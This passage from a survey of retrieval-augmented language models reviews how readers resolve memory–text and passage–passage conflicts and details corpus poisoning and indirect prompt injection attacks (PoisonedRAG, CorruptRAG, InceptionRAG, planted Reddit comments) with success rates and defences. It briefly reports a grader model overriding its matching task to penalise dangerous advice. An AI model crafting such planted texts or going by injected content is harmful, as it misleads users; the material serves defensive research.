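Fouilhé and colleagues give an example in which a model should trust the retrieved text over its memory. Argentina became football world champion in 2022 and lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained between the two tournaments learned that Argentina was the reigning champion, which is no longer true, and only the retrieved text can correct it. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, identifies such updates as a common cause of contradictions between a prompt and a model's memory. A model should trust its memory when the retrieved text is false, as in the passage that gave Milan as the capital of Sweden.

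A little arithmetic shows why no fixed rule will do. Let m be the probability that the model's memory is right about a question and t the probability that the retrieved text is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the text is the one that is right are

t(1 − m) : m(1 − t)

so the text is the better choice whenever t is greater than m. Suppose a collection of documents is right 95% of the time. If the model's memory for obscure films is right 60% of the time, the odds are 0.38 to 0.03, or about 13 to 1 in favour of the text. If its memory for capital cities is right 99.9% of the time, the odds are about 53 to 1 in favour of memory. The same documents deserve to win the first dispute and lose the second.

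Current models stick to what they learned in training more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones, but not often enough. In the conversations that Jeripity Venkata set up, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer for 71.0% of the questions about the best-known subjects.

The reader has no reliable estimate of either number. A model's confidence might help estimate m, but studies disagree about how well it reflects a conflict. Longpre and colleagues found that, on questions like those in its training data, their reader became less confident after a swap in about 74% of cases. Chen and colleagues found that confidence in the right answer fell in only 52% of cases on Natural Questions, even when they replaced that answer in every passage. The search score is little help in estimating t, because it barely depends on whether a passage is true.

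The right choice also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of a document wants to know what is in it, including its errors. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o had to grade an answer about whether people can treat toothache at home, where the reference answer was "yes". The passage supported this but also recommended motor oil and sandpaper, and the graded answer repeated that advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A health adviser should object to such advice, but the grader's task was only to check whether the answer matched the reference.

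The arithmetic also assumes that errors in the documents fall on questions at random, which is roughly true of honest mistakes but not of deliberate ones. If someone plants a passage to change the answer to one question, t may be close to zero for that question while the collection as a whole is still right 95% of the time. A reader that judges the passage by the collection's average will then trust it far too much.

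## When retrieved passages disagree with one another

Passages can contradict each other even when nobody has tried to mislead the system. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for questions that should each have one factual answer, and had annotators read the top ten results. For about 25% of the questions, the results supported more than one answer. For example, the results on when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out suggested July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

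Retrieved passages disagree for several reasons. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, give the example of the Florida panther, which is in decline according to one page and recovering according to another, probably because the second page is newer. They also found pages that seem to disagree about whether coral snakes live in Africa, because one covers species worldwide and the other only those in the United States. In other cases, one page is false. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, cite an Iranian news agency's report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. The BBC reported that Pogba called the story fake and planned to sue.

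A good answer would use the newer page about panthers, explain that there are different kinds of coral snake, and reject the story about Pogba.

### What the reader would need to know

To choose well between conflicting passages, the reader model would need information about each passage's date, the reliability of its source and the strength of its argument. It would also need information about whether the passages are independent, because ten pages copied from one press release are no better evidence than the press release itself.

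Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and both answers are equally likely before anyone reads anything. If a source is right with probability p, its passage multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p/(1 − p). For independent passages, therefore,

odds of "yes" = product of p/(1 − p) over the "yes" passages ÷ product of p/(1 − p) over the "no" passages

Suppose three passages from sources that are right 70% of the time support "yes", and one from a source that is right 90% of the time supports "no". If the four are independent, the odds of "yes" to "no" are (0.7/0.3)³ to 0.9/0.1, or 12.7 to 9, so "yes" is slightly more likely. If the three "yes" passages all copied the same text, they count as one, so the odds are 2.3 to 9 and "no" is almost four times as likely.

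When Liu and colleagues asked their annotators why they had chosen an answer, the most common reason was that most of the retrieved results supported it. Common sense and trust in the source also mattered, and the date mattered less. But only 29% of the questions with conflicting results had an answer that at least half of the results supported.

The three models in the study did worse when the results conflicted. GPT-4o mini's answers matched the expected one for 42.5% of the questions with conflicting results and 54.1% of the others, and the gap for Claude 3 Sonnet was 17 points. Conflict may not explain the whole difference, since questions with conflicting results may also be harder in other ways. Telling the models to follow the majority changed little. On the questions with conflicting results, it raised the scores of Claude 3 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-3 by about two points and lowered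 GPT-4o mini's by about two.

### Relevance and style

Wan and colleagues tested which features of a passage make a model adopt its answer. They had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for real pages on both sides. From each page they took the 512-token passage that best matched the question. They then gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and told it to use only that text. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supports.

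The study covered five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. For Llama 2, the tests used 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. In every model except GPT-4, the win rate rose strongly with the similarity between the paragraph's vector and the question's, the same kind of score a dense retriever uses. The paragraph's readability made no difference.

The researchers also edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared each edit's effect with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question, and then gave the question, raised the win rate substantially.

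These results need some caution because an early Claude model made the edits, and some of its attempts at a scientific style may have been poor. One of the edits meant to increase relevance added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, which could help by making the text clearer. The models also had no web addresses or dates to use. GPT-4, probably the strongest of the five models, didn't show the clear link with similarity, so current models may depend on similarity less.

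If a reader model favours relevant passages, a page written to resemble a likely question is more likely both to be retrieved and to influence the answer.

### Repetition

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, January 2026) tests larger groups of passages instead of pairs. Its GroupQA dataset contains 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. In one experiment, each model answered first without documents and then with a growing number of documents, up to ten, that supported the opposite answer. In separate versions, these were either different web documents or machine-written rewordings of a single one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model changed its answer, in a sample of 200 questions.

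| Model | Different documents | Rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

With 200 questions, a gap of six or seven points could be due to chance for any one model, but the rewordings did better in all four. Part of their advantage may come from better prose, since the web documents vary in quality. For a question about diamond mining, one document counted as evidence is a bibliography entry.

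When reworded copies of a passage changed a model's answer, it took 1.7 to 2.2 copies on average, so in many cases the answer changed only after a second or later copy. Those later copies contained no new evidence and shouldn't have affected the answer.

With only one or two documents, different documents changed Llama's answer more often than rewordings of the same document did, but rewordings became more effective as the number grew. Rewordings also had less effect when the prompt already contained a document supporting each side. In that case, different documents were more effective for Llama, though not consistently for the smaller models.

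Asking a model which document most influenced its answer is not much help. Naphade asked Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer the most, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right document for 26% of the questions. Wan and colleagues found little connection between how convincing a model rated a paragraph and how often the model's answer agreed with that paragraph.

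A count of how many sources repeat a claim can also mislead a model. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) studied groups of AI agents and found that the model making the group's decision gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents. It advises against presenting such counts as evidence when the sources are not independent.

### Counting passages

A simple way to settle a conflict is to have the model answer from each passage separately and take the most common answer. This prevents one very persuasive passage from dominating the rest, but it counts copies of the same passage as separate votes.

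Ge and colleagues tested this method on CONFACT, a dataset of 611 claims for which Google's top ten results included pages on both sides. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. With three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral, majority voting answered about 80% of the questions correctly, which was at least as accurate as giving the model all the passages together. But 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a system that always answered "no" would also have scored about 80%.

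They also report macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight, so a system that neglects the rarer kind scores poorly. Majority voting scored about 46, close to the 44 that always answering "no" would score, so it had evidently missed nearly all the true claims. Llama and Mistral scored 66 and 71 when they read the passages together and answered directly.

Ge and colleagues blame misleading sources that outnumber reliable ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because most of the evidence about nearly every true claim would have to be wrong. More likely, the models also tended to answer "no" whenever a single passage failed to confirm the claim, and the vote added up these answers. If so, besides its problem with copies, counting treats a passage's lack of support as evidence against the claim.

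### Misleading pages about politics and health

Text can mislead without containing an outright falsehood. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 related documents from Reddit. Some of these documents present opinions as facts, and others describe a different period from the one in the claim.

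All eight models in the study judged the claims less accurately when they could search these documents, even though the prompts warned that the text might be wrong or unrelated. With five documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 70.0% to 57.8%, while OpenAI's o4-mini lost only half a point. At least one of the five documents was misleading for 44.8% of the claims, compared with 21.3% when the system retrieved only one document.

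When the researchers supplied only misleading documents, accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, lower than guessing. This result is less informative than it seems, because they labeled a document misleading if GPT-4 judged the claim wrongly after reading it. They didn't check whether GPT-4 would have been wrong without the document, so some of these claims may have been hard. The method also favored documents that mislead language models.

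That makes the comparison with people unfair too. On 64 examples, two people with little knowledge of politics improved when they saw the documents, and two experts stayed about as accurate, but nobody had chosen the documents to fool people. The results with ordinary search are fairer and show that Reddit posts made these models worse at judging political claims, though a search of the whole web would also have returned news reports and official figures.

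Health questions allow a clearer test because medical evidence often settles the answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. A harmful page contradicts the medical consensus. Twenty-seven questions covered general health, including duct tape for warts, and 22 covered Covid-19. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model got no page, one helpful page or one harmful page.

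| Model | General: none | Helpful | Harmful | Covid-19: none | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 66.2 |

A single harmful page roughly halved accuracy on general health questions but reduced it much less on Covid-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more thoroughly to resist misinformation about the pandemic. The result also fits the earlier finding that well-known facts are harder to override.

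The user's wording also mattered. With a harmful page about general health, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 50.9% of the time when the question assumed the truth, and 32.6% when it assumed something false. A question with a false assumption might begin "My doctor told me that" and continue with a false claim.

### Mixing good and bad passages

Most searches return a mixture of helpful and harmful pages, so Amirshahi and colleagues combined helpful pages with harmful ones and with several kinds of machine-written false documents. On general health questions whose wording assumed the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right only 1.7% of the time when it was given only the most damaging kind of false document. Adding one helpful page raised its accuracy to 39.1% when the page came before the false document and 45.0% when it came after.

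The ratio of helpful to bad passages mattered even more. With eight helpful passages and two bad ones, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. With two helpful passages and eight of the most damaging false ones, it answered about 4% of the same kind of question correctly. But the larger group always came first in the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of position.

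Position alone seems to have a small effect that varies between studies. Naphade found that Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting it came first. In the health study, GPT-4.1 tended to do slightly better when the helpful page came second, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis that extends the health study to scientific claims and news rumours, found that order affected the models' verdicts on these. No position is therefore reliably safe, and a system that always puts its best match first may favour that passage because of its position, whether or not it is true.

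In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) varied the proportion of false passages in smaller steps. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and two older models, GPT-4o and Llama. Each question came with three passages, some from Wikipedia and some that Llama had written to contradict the right answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly without passages but got wrong with them. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly and Llama 49.

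| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The result in the first row is surprising because none of those passages was meant to mislead. But Yigit-Sert chose them by matching words and cut them to a few sentences, so they may often have lacked the answer.

The study's confidence scores support the same conclusion. Yigit-Sert rated each answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average with three false passages than with none. Since the maximum is 2, its wrong answers with only the Wikipedia passages averaged at most 0.4. Most of them must have been hedged, and perhaps GPT-4o often replied that the passages didn't settle the question.

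The first row therefore probably reflects unhelpful passages more than false beliefs. Compared with that row, GPT-4o answered three fewer of its 74 questions correctly with one false passage, and 14 fewer with three. With three, its wrong answers were also worded much more firmly. One model correctly answered that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but changed its answer to 97 billion when two of the three passages were false.

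The exact percentages probably don't apply to the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in these results is GPT-5, released in 2025, and Amirshahi and colleagues gave it only one page at a time. Several of the other models are small or date from 2023 and 2024. But GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4.1 at resisting a harmful page about general health, so these studies give little sign that newer models have solved the problem.

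### Naming the publisher

Both Wan and colleagues and Naphade removed information about who had published each document. Would the models have judged better with it?

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies how a stated source affects a model's choice between conflicting facts, and distinguishes two kinds of credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as that a government website is more reliable than a social media post. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report about a particular source.

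Ge and colleagues tested the second kind. They took descriptions of news outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for accuracy and bias, and placed each one beside the passage from that outlet. When the models answered directly, accuracy on the 611 claims rose from 71.4% to 73.2% for Llama, from 78.4% to 79.2% for Qwen2 and from 77.6% to 79.9% for Mistral. These gains are small, but all three models also improved on a subset of 287 claims for which human annotators had confirmed the conflict.

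Information about source credibility was less useful for choosing which passages to show the reader model. Removing pages from unreliable outlets changed accuracy by less than a quarter of a point. Adding a credibility score to the relevance score lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, partly because the most credible outlet may not have the passage that answers the question. Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping only results from trusted sources.

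The gains may be modest partly because an outlet's general reliability doesn't settle whether it is right about a particular claim, and partly because many websites have no rating. Ge and colleagues tried to make up for the missing ratings with descriptions that a language model wrote after searching for information about the outlet, but this brought no clear improvement over the human ratings alone.

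People find these judgements difficult as well. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged some sources of misleading pages as unreliable, and the annotators rated 69.8% of those sources as trustworthy. In a small test with 20 claims, four language processing researchers were right 49.5% of the time without information about the sources and 50.3% of the time with it. They often answered that they were unsure.

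## Passages planted to change an answer

An attacker who plants text in a corpus can word it so that the retriever selects it and the reader model gives the answer the attacker wants. In laboratory tests, such attacks have often succeeded more than 90% of the time. The success rate depends heavily on how many of the passages given to the model come from the attacker, and on whether the other passages contain the right answer.

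### What the attacker can do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack. The attacker picks a question, such as "Who runs OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can add a few texts per question to the corpus, for example by editing Wikipedia, publishing a website or, as an insider, saving a file among a company's documents.

The attacker can't see the corpus or send questions to the reader. The test has two versions. In the stricter one, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever. In the other, the attacker has the retriever's weights, which is realistic for the many systems that use a public retriever. The two versions gave similar results, and the PoisonedRAG figures below come from the stricter one.

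The attacker knows which question people will ask. About half of the 64 attack papers in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed set of known questions. The attack can still work when the wording changes. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions after planting their texts, the success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

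The attack needs only a few malicious edits. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could make such edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and they describe it as conservative. The estimate comes from research on poisoning training data, so it is most relevant to systems that index a stored copy of Wikipedia. Volunteers may revert a false edit within the hour, but a stored copy made before then keeps the edit until the operator replaces that copy.

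### Two conditions for success

Zou and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise:

success rate = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[reader(qᵢ, top-k(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = rᵢ]

Here D is the original corpus, Γ is the set of planted texts, and D ∪ Γ is the corpus with those texts added. The attacker has M target questions and chooses a false answer rᵢ for each question qᵢ. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the reader gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the attack works on 97 of 100 questions, the success rate is 0.97.

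An attacker can't directly maximise how often the reader gives the false answer without access to the corpus and the reader. Zou and colleagues therefore derive two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text is among the top-k passages for the question. The generation condition is that the text leads the reader to the false answer, which they check by giving a language model that text alone.

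The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question matches it more closely than almost any other text, but contains no false answer. PoisonedRAG therefore gives each planted text two parts, one for each condition.

The researchers also planted each part separately to find out what it contributes. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a dataset built from web pages found through Bing. "Share" is the percentage of the reader's five passages that came from the attacker, and "success" is the percentage of questions the reader answered as the attacker intended.

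| Planted text | Natural Questions: share | Success | HotpotQA: share | Success | MS-MARCO: share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100 | 3 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 2 |
| False text alone | 48 | 69 | 99 | 100 | 36 | 57 |
| Both parts | 96 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 91 |

Planting the question alone filled all five places but almost never produced the false answer. An older attack from 2023, which plants strings of meaningless characters optimised for the retriever, failed in the same way, succeeding 1% of the time on Natural Questions. Another method optimises a string of characters to push the language model towards the chosen answer. The retriever never returned these strings, and the method succeeded 2% of the time.

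The false text alone did much better. On Natural Questions it made up about half of the passages the reader received and succeeded 69% of the time, so the part aimed at the retriever raised the success rate by 28 points. On HotpotQA that part added nothing. HotpotQA's questions tend to name specific people and works, and a false text that answers such a question probably repeats those names anyway.

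The HotpotQA result suggests that people can cause this harm without technical skill. Someone who writes a short, clear and false statement on the right subject may meet both conditions without knowing that retrievers exist.

### How the test produced 97%

Zou and colleagues added five texts for each of 100 target questions to the Natural Questions corpus, which had about 2.7 million passages. Across eight readers, the attack succeeded 88% to 97% of the time, reaching 97% with both Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

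The planted texts for any one question made up fewer than two in a million passages. But a large corpus gives little protection when the language model receives only the five top-ranked passages. With a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions.

Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not chosen, only 0.3% led the system to retrieve a planted text, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checked the system's accuracy on a random sample of questions would therefore see nothing wrong.

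However, the number of planted texts matched the number of passages the reader received, and the planted texts ranked so highly that the reader usually received nothing else. When the researchers controlled how many of the five passages were planted, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. In the main test, an average of 4.8 of the five were planted. If four were planted for a fifth of the questions and five for the rest, the expected success rate would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 100% = 98%, close to the 97% observed.

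So the headline figure mostly measures what a reader does when all its passages support the same false answer. The 48% for a single planted text is a better guide to what happens when the reader also sees ordinary passages. The attack's success rate also fell when the reader received many more passages. On HotpotQA, it was 41% with 50 passages per question, five of them planted, which is still high for a tenth of the evidence.

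Other features of the test favoured the attacker. The prompt told the model to answer from the supplied text and to say so if it couldn't find the answer there. In Jeripity Venkata's later tests, a stricter instruction to use only the document made all five models follow a false document every time. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions correctly, so for many questions there was no correct answer for the planted text to change.

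All the questions had short factual answers, and an attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This included some replies that mentioned the false answer but rejected it. In one, GPT-4 named John Williams as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When the researchers checked the replies by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. The test doesn't cover open questions, such as which of two treatments is better, where an attacker might only want to make a long answer more favorable to one side.

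### Corpora with more right answers

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of their questions from Natural Questions, compared with the 97% originally reported. They attribute most of the gap to the change of reader.

They then added more passages that supported the right answers. PoisonedRAG's success fell to 11% with a medium number of extra passages and to 3% with a large number. One reason is that the new passages took places in the top five, so the attacker's share of those places fell from 96% to 48% and then to 19%.

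That can't be the only reason, because 48% of five passages is between two and three, and two planted passages were enough for 76% success in Zou and colleagues' test. The two tests used different readers, but the other retrieved passages also differed. In the original Natural Questions corpus, most questions retrieve only one passage with the right answer, so the passages retrieved alongside a planted text often don't help. In the enlarged corpus, those passages usually state the right answer.

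The protection therefore depends on how many pages cover the subject. The web has thousands of pages on who runs OpenAI, but it may have only one or two on a small company's refund policy or a minor politician's record. For subjects with so few pages, the results from the original corpus are probably more realistic.

Some attacks did much worse on the benchmark than originally reported. BadRAG and Phantom, which plant texts meant to make a system refuse any question containing a trigger word, succeeded 35% and 0% of the time, respectively, on Natural Questions. Attacks were also weaker in conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns and so searches for something slightly different from what the attacker expected.

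### Attacks with one or two texts

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted text per question. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded 97% and 95% of the time when one of the five passages given to the model was planted. PoisonedRAG succeeded 69% of the time with a single planted text. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the model received 30 passages instead of five.

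CorruptRAG's planted text, unlike PoisonedRAG's, also counters the evidence against it by presenting the right answer as outdated. The attacker has to know the right answer, but can easily find it by asking the system. The attack exploits the fact that a model must accept newer claims to stay current, and the model has no independent way to check which claim is newer.

Such a text can still fail to reach the reader. In the benchmark's medium-sized expansion, one version of CorruptRAG fell from 89% to 14% as the new passages pushed it out of the top five, while the other fell from 88% to 50%. Rerankers can also remove it. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), a reranker trained only on harmless data cut one version of CorruptRAG from 85.8% to 3.0%, but plain false text only from 37.0% to 27.6%. The features that make an attack powerful may also make it easier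 to detect.

A later attack splits a false claim across two texts. Neither states the claim, but a reader that combines them will infer it. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted two texts per question and gave the reader ten passages. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of their targets from Natural Questions, compared with 32.3% for PoisonedRAG, which also used two texts.

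The second figure comes from a direct test of the original design. When other passages outnumbered the planted ones by four to one, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by about two thirds, but on HotpotQA it was still 76.2%.

The 88.0% success rate depended on extra wording optimised to make the two texts persuasive, as well as on splitting the claim between them. Without that wording, they succeeded only 42.0% of the time. The attacker could also query the target system and adjust the wording, with up to 25 attempts per question. PoisonedRAG's attacker never queries the system, so the comparison favours the newer attack. An operator might also notice someone repeatedly asking the same question.

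*InceptionRAG* worked better on large models than on small ones, and succeeded only 46% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers attribute this to small models often failing to connect the two texts. If so, better reasoning can make a model easier to mislead, at least when each passage looks harmless and the falsehood is in the conclusion the model draws from them.

### Several attackers at once

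Several attackers may target the same question, such as rival companies that each want a chatbot to recommend their product. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, simulated this by having randomly chosen attack methods promote different false answers to the same question. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 73.8% alone to 7.6% in competition, largely because rivals' texts displaced its own among the retrieved passages. GASLITE, a method that uses knowledge of the retriever's internals, fell less, from 87.2% to 57.7%.

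They summarise the contest with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method a strength θ:

P(method i beats method j) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

GASLITE's strength is 1.69 and PoisonedRAG's is −0.23, so the model predicts that GASLITE would win about 87% of their contests.

Competition between attackers who want different answers lowers the success rate of most of them, because they can't normally all succeed. This doesn't necessarily help the user, since the rates would fall even if the system never gave the right answer.

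### Planted claims and planted instructions

Zou and colleagues also tested planted instructions, which Tran and colleagues call indirect prompt injection. These succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 93% on HotpotQA.

Developers try to train models to ignore commands in retrieved documents and obey only the user and the operator. A model can learn this perfectly and still accept false statements from those documents, because it is supposed to use them as sources of information. For example, a page that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum can mislead the model without containing any commands.

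Planted instructions and planted false statements also differ in how they can be detected. An instruction usually stands out by its form, because encyclopedia articles don't normally tell a language model how to reply. A false statement can have the same form as a true one, so to reject it, the model needs correct information from its training or other evidence about the claim or its source.

In the CorruptRAG experiments on Natural Questions, two defences designed for planted instructions did little against CorruptRAG's own texts. The first defence tells the reader model to ignore commands in the retrieved text. It reduced the success of planted instructions from 78% to 63%, but one version of CorruptRAG stayed at 94% and the other fell only from 93% to 92%. The second uses a language model to detect malicious passages. It caught 95% of the planted instructions, which cut their success to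 6%, but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and the two versions still succeeded 94% and 92% of the time.

These defences work outside the model and don't change its training, so the results support the argument about training only indirectly. Xu and colleagues conclude that detecting injected prompts and aligning the model can each limit the damage, but neither prevents corpus poisoning by itself.

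Planted claims and planted instructions can overlap. A passage that calls all other sources outdated is a claim in form but works much like an instruction about which passage to follow. Some measures also help against both kinds of attack. In the benchmark's tests, adding more passages with right answers cut the success rate of one type of planted instruction from 97% to 14%, mainly because fewer of the instructions reached the reader.

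### Results on newer models

Most of the figures so far come from models that are now obsolete. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five attacks, each using a single document, on four frontier models and four cheaper ones. All five were less effective against the frontier models, though the gap varied widely between attacks. The paper suggests that stronger models are better at checking a planted claim against what they learned in training, and at discounting invented authorities.

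Newer models have not always been more resistant, however. The paper's own attack succeeded 52.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. Even at the lowest rate, one document determined the answer to about two in five targeted questions.

Planted images can also change a model's answer. *Vis-Poison* (2026) tested systems that retrieve images, and the attack succeeded about 41 to 63% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, depending on the setting. It was more effective on questions the models could not answer reliably without the image. This matches the pattern for text, where models abandon obscure facts more readily than well-known ones.

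Agents take more steps between the planted text and the result, and a capable model may reject the text at one of them. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) gave false technical write-ups to security agents built on Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini. Some misled both an older and a newer generation of Claude, some only the less capable one, and some neither. When an attack failed, it was often because the model had received the text but rejected its claim.

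A model that rejects one false item may still accept several that agree. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), agents consulted a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a false claim in none of 30 trials when one planted entry supported it, in 53.3% of trials when three did, and in 80.0% when five did. The five included a supposed code review and a supposed security audit. The attacker wrote all of the entries, so they were no more independent than the reworded copies of one document that swayed models in Naphade's experiments.

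In another of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false information in 96.7% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini nearly always rejected it. But in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, an earlier Claude model resisted planted passages markedly better than the other models. The model versions and tasks differ, so a model's resistance to false passages in a question-answering test is weak evidence of how it will treat false entries in a database.

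## Errors and manipulation in AI search products

In the laboratory attacks, researchers planted their texts directly in the corpus. On the live web, a search engine has to rank a page above many others before a chatbot reads it, and a moderator may delete the page before then. The companies also keep their retrieval systems closed, so outsiders can do little more than ask questions and examine the answers.

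### Comments on pages that agents already read

An attacker can avoid the ranking problem by writing on a page that already ranks well. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tried this on the research agents that kept retrieving the same Reddit threads and videos for related questions. The attacker finds a user-written page that keeps coming up on a topic and adds a comment recommending a product. The attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask or which searches the agent will run.

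The researchers simulated the attack by intercepting the agents' search results. Whenever the chosen page came up, they added about 13 words to its search snippet, which is typically about 25 words long. One addition recommended Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist. The agent's report then called it "highly recommended", alongside several real restaurants, and cited the Reddit page.

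The researchers measured success in three stages: whether the agent received the added text, whether its report cited the page, and whether the report named the invented product. The table gives the percentages for 176 questions when they altered one page per topic.

| Agent | Received the text | Cited the page | Named the product | Named it, if the text was received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
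| STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The paper's headline range of 38 to 51% matches the last column, so it leaves out runs where the agent never came across the page. Across all runs, the attack got the product into 22 to 37% of reports.

A real comment would reach the snippet only if the search engine picked that part of the page. The researchers therefore also tested agents that read whole Reddit threads with a text of about 130 words at the end. The text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but they still named the product in 30 to 53% of the runs in which they received the text, or 18 to 31% of all runs.

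Zhang and colleagues attacked only these three open systems, all running on the older model GPT-4o-mini. They did not attack commercial chatbots because that would have required publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. Instead, they counted the sources that two commercial agents cited for the same questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research. For 19 questions, it cited the same YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract. User-written pages made up only 0.4% of citations in OpenAI Deep Research, or three out of 748. OpenAI's agent may avoid such pages, or it may read them without citing them.

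An attack's success also depends on what the attacker wants. Adding a name to a list of restaurants is much easier than overturning an answer that other pages support, and no page on the web contradicted the claim that Sol Azteca was good. When the agents received the planted text, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100% of runs but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0 to 30%. The researchers suspect that the model gives less weight to claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. They chose topics on which user-written pages were likely to matter and did not test how long a planted comment would survive moderation.

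### Campaigns on the live web

In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said sellers were posting disguised promotions there so that chatbots would pick them up, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The moderators could not tell whether the posts had changed any chatbot's answers.

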